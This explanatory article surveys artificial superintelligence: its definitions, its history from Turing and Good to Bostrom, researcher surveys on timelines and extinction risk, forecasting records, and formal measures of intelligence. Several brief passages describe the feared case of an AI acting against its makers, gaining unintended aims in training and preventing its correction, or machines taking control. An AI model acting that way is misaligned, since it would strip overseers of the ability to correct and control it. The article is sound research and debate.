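# Artificial superintelligence as a research concern: what researchers work on and why the idea is contested

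## What is superintelligence, and how did it become a concern?

Superintelligence means intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". Such an intellect could in principle be biological, but almost everyone who now uses the word means a machine, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI. Nobody had built one by December 2026.

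A chess engine meets half of that definition, since it far outperforms humans but only in one domain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines have improved since. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough to play at grandmaster level, although Bostrom writes that people once thought this would require a good deal of general intelligence, including abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking. The engine searches through a vast number of possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to, which doesn't help it prepare a tax return. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

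Even at chess, a strong engine can misjudge a position that a human reads correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can tell that Black will move the king back and forth until the game is drawn. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, scores the position as a win for White until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, which ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

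Researchers call a system of this kind narrow AI if it does only one thing, or a few related things, however well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks a human can do. Definitions differ in detail, and the differences affect whether existing systems count. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports on four scholars there who hold that current language models already qualify. Superintelligence is more demanding than AGI. A machine that matched a competent office worker at every mental task would be an AGI, but it would fall well short of a machine that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers and military planners at their own work. Most of the literature treats these categories as successive stages, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that they sit on a single scale.

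### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

One of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom described is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a working computer model of a brain, on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes his claim that at ten thousand times human speed the emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours at that speed is a little over nine centuries.) To a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human's, the outside world would seem almost frozen, and a teacup that takes half a second to reach the carpet would seem to fall for about eighty minutes.

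The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. An example could be a hundred thousand copies of a capable program, each reading a different part of the literature on a disease and pooling what they find. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that this form is limited because it suits work that divides into parallel parts, and the smaller intellects have to spend effort communicating. Ten people looking for one fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time.

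Quality superintelligence is harder to picture. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual illustration is the gap between people and other animals. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. If not, intelligence requires more than speed, and some thoughts may be beyond us as algebra is beyond a dog.

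Bostrom held that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, found this odd. He said that enormously faster processors had not by themselves made AI better, and that the improvement had come from better theories and algorithms, along with greater capacity. The history is fair, but it concerns faster chips running the same programs, whereas Bostrom's claim is about what a very fast researcher might invent. Wilks's stronger point is that thinking faster does not speed up physical work. An emulation that could write a thesis in an afternoon would still have to wait for any laboratory experiment the thesis needed.

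The case for machines in particular rests on their advantages in hardware and software. According to Bostrom's figures, as cited in the reading-group guide, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. Designers can also use more components than would fit in a skull. Engineers can edit a program or copy it along with its skills, which nobody can do with a person.

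### From Turing to the company names

People have worried about superintelligence for nearly as long as there have been computers. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Wilks quotes Turing as saying in the same year that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species ought to feel greatly humbled.

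I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea a name and a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century and that the first would incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about circuitry has held up better, since today's most capable AI systems are artificial neural networks. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell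 people how to keep it under control, but for decades few others in the field took up the point. Bostrom complains that the pioneers of AI expected human-level machines soon but mostly gave no thought to what would come after them.

Vinge first wrote about what he called the Singularity in January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said, more specifically, that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. That range had not yet ended at the close of 2026. He based the forecast on extrapolating the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge also thought no ban would work, because each advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure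 that somebody else got there first.

In an earlier article, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom had argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. In his 2014 book, he was more cautious about dates. He dropped the word "singularity", which he thought had too many utopian associations, and focused on whether people could control a superintelligent machine once they had one. After the book came out, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates publicly warned about AI, and Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

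AI researchers were much less receptive. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes how they reacted when Bostrom spoke at a large AI conference in Phoenix that year. Vincent Conitzer, then a computer scientist at Duke University, could not recall a more controversial speaker in recent years. Some researchers complained on social media that the platform gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others urged open-mindedness without endorsing his claims, and most, Conitzer assumed, shrugged and got on with their work. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew laughs by saying the talk had been blissfully devoid of data, though he granted that this was inherent in the problem. Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that an intelligence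 explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

Conitzer's explanation is mostly historical. More than once, methods that had looked impressive on toy problems failed on real ones, and the field lost funding and reputation in what people call an "AI winter". Researchers learned to avoid anything that seemed like hype, and many who worked on machine learning stopped calling their work AI. Bostrom had noticed the same habit, and quotes the AI veteran Nils Nilsson's complaint that concern for "respectability" had a stultifying effect on colleagues. Another reason was technical. Computers had beaten the best chess players using a special-purpose method, so researchers had grown used to concluding from each new success that the hard problems must lie elsewhere.

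That makes the silence of 2016 weak evidence about superintelligence either way. Conitzer himself gave the best reason not to rely on it. Most AI researchers had dismissed deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, until a persistent few made it work, and by 2016 it was behind the field's most striking results. If the experts could miss that, their predictions beyond the next few years were not worth much. Superintelligence still met with skepticism in 2019, when Wilks called Bostrom's book closer to science fiction than to a study of AI. He objected that its arguments assumed machines built around inference and explicit goals, although the field had moved to learning from large amounts of data.

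After 2023, the word "superintelligence" spread from philosophy books to company names. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published recommendations for governing superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within ten years. Sutskever left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated purpose is to build safe superintelligence without making other products first. Investors valued it at $30 billion in February 2025, when it had no product. Later in 2025, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. These names are poor evidence that superintelligence is near, but people with very large budgets now say they are aiming to build it.

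The concern is that a system that could outthink its makers might act against them, either because they gave it the wrong aims or because it acquired others in training, and might also be able to stop them from correcting the mistake. The Oxford Martin School's page summarising Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

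### Benchmarks and time horizons

Much of the argument since 2023 has depended on measurements, including benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as two hundred mathematics problems with known answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Chess was an informal benchmark for decades, and it showed that a system can score very well using methods that don't carry over to other tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests. Language models can now beat the human average on these tests, but the scores were at best a sign of wider ability in humans, and they may not be a sign of anything similar in machines. Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing the best systems once those systems all score close to 100 per cent.

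A time horizon is a measure that is meant to stay informative as AI systems improve. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025.

Here is how it works, with invented numbers. Testers collect several hundred programming tasks and time skilled programmers on each of them. Then they run the AI system on the same tasks. Suppose it completes 92 per cent of the tasks that take a person fifteen minutes, 77 per cent of the one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of the four-hour tasks and 23 per cent of the sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent time horizon is four hours. Results in practice are never so tidy, so the testers fit a curve to them, for instance

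success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human's time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and k at about 0.87, the curve gives the percentages above. It also gives the horizon for a stricter standard: the system reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. So a headline figure means little without the success rate attached to it.

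The hours in a time horizon measure how long a human takes to do the task. The AI system may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or run for a day and fail. The figure applies only to the kind of task tested, so a four-hour horizon in programming does not establish a four-hour horizon in negotiating contracts.

### Possible, soon, or worth studying

People who argue about superintelligence often confuse three questions: whether it is possible, when it might come, and whether it deserves research now. The first depends on whether brains do something that machines cannot, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle have argued in different ways, and on whether human ability is already near an upper limit. Failed predictions about timing have almost no bearing on that question. The machine Good predicted for the twentieth century was never built, but this shows only that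 the engineering was harder than he thought.

When superintelligence might arrive depends on trends and obstacles, and a missed deadline is evidence against the forecasting method that produced it. Forecasts can be too late as well as too early, since AI researchers have been surprised both by what machines could suddenly do and by what they could not.

Predicting when superintelligence will arrive does not settle the practical question of whether to study it now. Someone who expects it in fifty years may want to start at once if the work will take that long, while someone who expects it in five may still think that tests on today's systems will teach us nothing about it. Bostrom thought the stakes were high enough that the prospect deserved the utmost seriousness even at a moderately small probability. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the Phoenix audience that such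 concern was like responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by talking about all the ways people could abuse it. Dietterich's request for an experiment is harder to answer, because researchers would have to say what they could usefully do before the machine exists.

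## Do AI researchers take it seriously, and when do they expect it?

Conitzer was guessing when he wrote that most AI researchers shrugged at Bostrom's talk in 2016, but several groups have since surveyed thousands of researchers about advanced AI. A large part of the field takes the prospect seriously, including the chance of catastrophe, although few name catastrophe as their main worry. Researchers disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, and changing only the wording of the question can move the average answer by about seventy years. The survey groups usually ask about machines that can match or beat people at all their work, which is closer to AGI, and rarely about superintelligence itself.

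### Dates for human-level machines

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey to ask AI researchers for dates. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their answers alongside those of 738 researchers the group surveyed in the summer of 2022.

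The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date had been 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

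The 2047 figure is easy to misread. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points. Then they averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i assigns to such machines being feasible by year t, and n is the number of respondents, 1,714 for this question. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches one half. Suppose three people put the chance by 2047 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, although one of them is nearly certain and another thinks it very unlikely. The survey's actual answers also ranged widely.

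The forecasts also depended on how AI Impacts asked the question. It randomly assigned some respondents to give the year for a set probability, such as 50 per cent, and others to give the probability for a set year, such as twenty years ahead. Those who gave years reached a 50 per cent chance after 17 years, or about 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it may not match any respondent's own forecast.

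AI Impacts found a bigger gap when it asked about jobs. Another 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116, about seventy years later than the forecast for every task. The two dates should be close, since a job is made up of tasks and machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job as well. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

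Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about jobs drew later dates than the question about tasks. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs, though that is a guess. AI Impacts also asked people how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started in it. Extending those rates of progress forward gave a median of 19 years. The survey is poor evidence for any particular year, but it is decent evidence that many researchers think human-level machines could arrive within a normal career.

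In the survey question closest to superintelligence, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines after decades, but allowed that it might take only a year or two. AI Impacts also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, this speeds up the improvement of AI, and within five years technological progress is more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave an "even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. On a related question about a dramatic worldwide speed-up in technology, the medians were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty.

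### Probabilities and worries

AI Impacts asked its respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most (68 per cent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

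Three further versions of the question were directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The share was 51 per cent for a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI and 47 per cent for one caused by AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered the two versions, and a four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

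Experts sampled in other ways have tended to give lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. In another 2022 survey, by Michael and colleagues, 36 per cent of computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

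The AI Impacts survey described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system would carry out a request literally, even if the result was not what people intended. Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Yet 55 per cent of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

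The researchers surveyed were almost evenly split on the pace of progress. Asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. Three years later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The difference may be due as much to the sample and the wording as to any change in researchers' views.

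*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers. About 7.6 per cent began the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Instead of requesting a probability, the team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent wrote about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably irreversible disaster. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. The team concluded that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase taken from Narayanan and Kapoor, rather than as potential superintelligence.

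Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", but the team asked about only one worry, and a researcher whose chief worry is fraud may also be concerned about extinction. The 3 per cent figure for existential risk also depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. They used about fifty categories, with separate ones for "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent). Combining these four with existential risk would give at most 12 per cent, and probably less, since one answer could fall into several categories. That would still be a small minority, though as large as the biggest single category in the team's list.

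Just over half of the same respondents (51 per cent) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest took neither side. The team did not define AGI or give a date, so someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both agree. Among believers in inevitability, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 per cent of non-believers. Non-believers were much more likely to name hype (10 per cent against 2 per cent). Believers were also more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks overall, as Tech Brew (2025) reported.

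The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a smaller survey in March 2025, with 475 respondents, that asked about the route to AGI. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question did not ask when AGI would come, although people often quote the result as evidence that experts think it is far away. Researchers who expect a new method to make AGI possible within ten years should also have answered "unlikely". In the same survey, 77 per cent prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, which is a view about what the field should do.

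The same researcher could belong to the most quoted group in each of these surveys. She might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually wipe people out, but worry most about faked video because it already causes trouble. She might also expect machines to outdo people at everything by about 2047, but only after somebody invents a better way for them to learn. AI Impacts would count her among those who see a serious risk of extinction, the UCL team among those worried about misinformation, and the AAAI among the skeptics about scaling.

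The probabilities are more direct evidence of whether researchers take catastrophe seriously, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be grave even if it were nobody's chief worry. But they may not reflect real beliefs. In January 2024, news coverage reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues think the survey's framing undermines its findings. They argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also say that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

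They are right to question whether the respondents have privileged knowledge. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that experts in AI may have no particular skill at forecasting. A respondent who has never thought about extinction will still enter a number, and 5 and 10 are the obvious small ones to choose. The complaint about variety is weaker, because AI Impacts published the spread of individual answers and asked about eleven possible harms, most of which had nothing to do with extinction. False information ranked highest, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Disinformation was also among the top three when the UCL team gave its respondents a list of harms. So the two surveys roughly agree where their questions are similar.

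Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, responds to questions about the survey's method, and O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to that response. The team had already defended the method in the published survey. They varied the wording at random to measure its effects, and the median answers to the extinction questions were all 5 or 10 per cent. They also found similar response rates for most groups, although this cannot rule out that worried people within each group were keener to reply. The UCL team admits the same weakness in its own sample.

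### Company researchers and academics

Surveys of this size reveal little about why people hold their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of the people who design, train and test AI models. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, and nine were academics.

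Twenty of the 25 participants placed it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would make other dangers arrive sooner. One said it "just speeds up other threat models". Another common fear, raised in 17 interviews, was that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, with each generation helping to build a better one.

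They disagreed more about how hard it would be. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from existing coding tools to automated research through incremental improvements. The academics held a wider range of views, and several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

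The participants had several explanations for the split. Some at the companies said they had watched the systems improve for years and had seen confident arguments about what the next ones would be unable to do turn out to be false. Others mentioned selection, since academics who believe strongly in the prospect often leave to join a frontier company. Incentives also differ. Companies need investors, who reward large promises, while a professor described academic culture as one in which a person who isn't criticising is seen as not knowing enough. Academics also face professional risk. One participant said that those who bring up an intelligence explosion may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought it could cost them funding. These concerns fit Conitzer's account of what the field learned from the AI winters.

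Of these explanations, only first-hand experience gives outsiders a reason to think the company researchers are right. Selection, incentives and fear for reputation would produce the same split whichever side was wrong. Even first-hand experience can mislead, because people inside a company see most clearly the kinds of work at which their systems are improving. The concern extends beyond the few who gave interviews. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

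The 20 out of 25 does not mean that 80 per cent of AI researchers agree, because the people who accepted Field and colleagues' 182 invitations had probably thought about the subject more than most. Seven participants came from searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight from conference workshops, some of them on related themes. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts, including contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewers did ask participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

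The counts also depended on judgment. Severin Field drew up the categories alone and used the AI model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, but according to the main text, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus, and the study is more useful for the reasons participants gave than for its totals.

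### What a standing panel of forecasters expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a standing group new questions every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute uses "expert" broadly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the rest were economists or research staff at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

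The eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI unusually exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming it did.

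The median expert put the probability at 80 per cent and the date at 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, and 2047. News of such results tends to lose the "if". Since the expert date applies only to the 80 per cent of cases in which the panel does come to agree, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. It reaches even odds when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, which falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

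The panel's forecast is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. In 2026, after two and a half more years of fast progress, the panel gave a later date for an easier milestone. The most likely reason is that the two groups are made up of different people. Economists and policy staff, who made up more than half of the experts in the second wave, may expect more obstacles than machine learning researchers do. The panel was also predicting its own future judgment, which could lag behind the technology.

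Neither milestone amounts to superintelligence. The closest thing to a forecast of something larger used a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave an 11 per cent chance that AI would reach the top level by 2040, which the scale illustrates with the rise of humans. They gave the highest probability, 35 per cent, to AI being a technology of the century, like electricity. Experts who had answered the same question the previous summer had raised their estimates a little, and superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much.

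Later waves covered the consequences of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on Wave 9, about catastrophes, cybercrime and government limits on releasing models, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on Wave 10, about possible benefits such as longer lives.

### What past forecasting errors imply

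Some of the panel's short-range forecasts were out of date within weeks. In a survey wave that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent by the time the results came out. The jump was smaller than it looks, because the set contained only fifteen problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one.

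The panel nearly made a similar error in the spring. METR's time horizon for 80 per cent success was an hour and a half when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In an earlier study, the institute had also found that both superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

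Other forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions that participants in its survey made for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI. The same participants' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Readers might naturally conclude from the benchmark results that the 2030 date is probably right too.

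Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared how accurately two groups had forecast AI progress in 2025: people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean anything, so the results don't help show whether early or late dates are more likely to be right.

People who expect the same test scores can still disagree about what those scores will lead to. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two such forecasters might both correctly predict that a model will score 90 per cent on a programming test next year. The result would not settle their disagreement if one thinks a system that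 good could soon run most of a research laboratory and the other thinks programming is a small part of what makes a laboratory productive.

Revenue is an even less direct guide. It rises when many customers find a product useful at an acceptable price. A system that handled routine correspondence for half the world's offices could earn enormous sums without doing anything better than a good clerk. Forecasters who underestimated revenue underestimated demand, which is a different mistake from underestimating intelligence.

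Still, the errors make it hard to take comfort from distant dates. The panellists' median forecast for a programming test proved wrong within weeks, so their median date of 2050 for AGI doesn't deserve much trust. On measurable tasks, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. A reader who gives weight to expert opinion should probably assume somewhat earlier dates than the experts give, especially for abilities that resemble the tests. But researchers have also moved some of their dates later. AI Impacts asked about 18 of its milestones in 2016, and in the later surveys the expected date was later for 15 of them.

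## Can superintelligence be defined well enough to study?

The survey groups mostly avoided asking about superintelligence, which is harder to define than the milestones they used instead. Bostrom called his definition tentative. It does not specify how far ahead of people the machine must be, how many exceptions "virtually all domains" allows, or whether the comparison is with average adults or the best specialists. Critics conclude that the term cannot guide research, because without an agreed test nobody can tell whether an experiment has brought superintelligence closer. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes this criticism of AGI. The rival views it collects include Bostrom's definition and computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 opinion that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of itself".

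Nguyen (2026) explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a science's concepts determine what needs explaining, what counts as evidence and how to measure progress, so without a clear idea of intelligence, each group of researchers ends up judging itself by its own tasks. One team studied OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that current systems were not as smart as a house cat. The team was impressed by the range of things GPT-4 could do, while LeCun had planning and an understanding of the world in mind, so they could have disagreed about intelligence even if they had agreed about every test result.

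Researchers have tried to define superintelligence precisely by scoring systems on all computable problems, by grading them against people, by testing a list of mental abilities, and by counting what they produce. To compare these approaches, imagine a system called Prover. It proves theorems that no living mathematician has been able to prove, and it reads and writes mathematical prose. It remembers nothing from one session to the next, and it could not run a restaurant kitchen because it can't plan a menu, keep track of stock, calm an angry cook or lift a pan.

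### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent being tested, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment, μ, is any setting that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

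The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment, and it halves with each extra bit of complexity. Weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58.

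No computer, however fast, can calculate this score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out any shorter program that describes the same environment. That means running the shorter programs to see what they produce, but some of them never stop, and no general method can tell which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) identifies this "halting problem" as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a substitute that researchers can calculate, and describes the original as a theoretical definition unsuited to testing real agents directly.

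Prover would score very low. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, Deep Blue, which earns a high reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess has only a small weight in the sum. They conclude that a crude program that records which actions brought rewards, and mostly repeats them, is more intelligent than Deep Blue. That program would presumably score higher than Prover too.

That ranking makes some sense as a judgment of generality, but the weights are hard to defend. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. Most practical work, including running a kitchen, would take far more than that to describe and so would hardly count. The score also depends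 on the reference machine, the theoretical computer that runs the programs whose length defines K. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable choice. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

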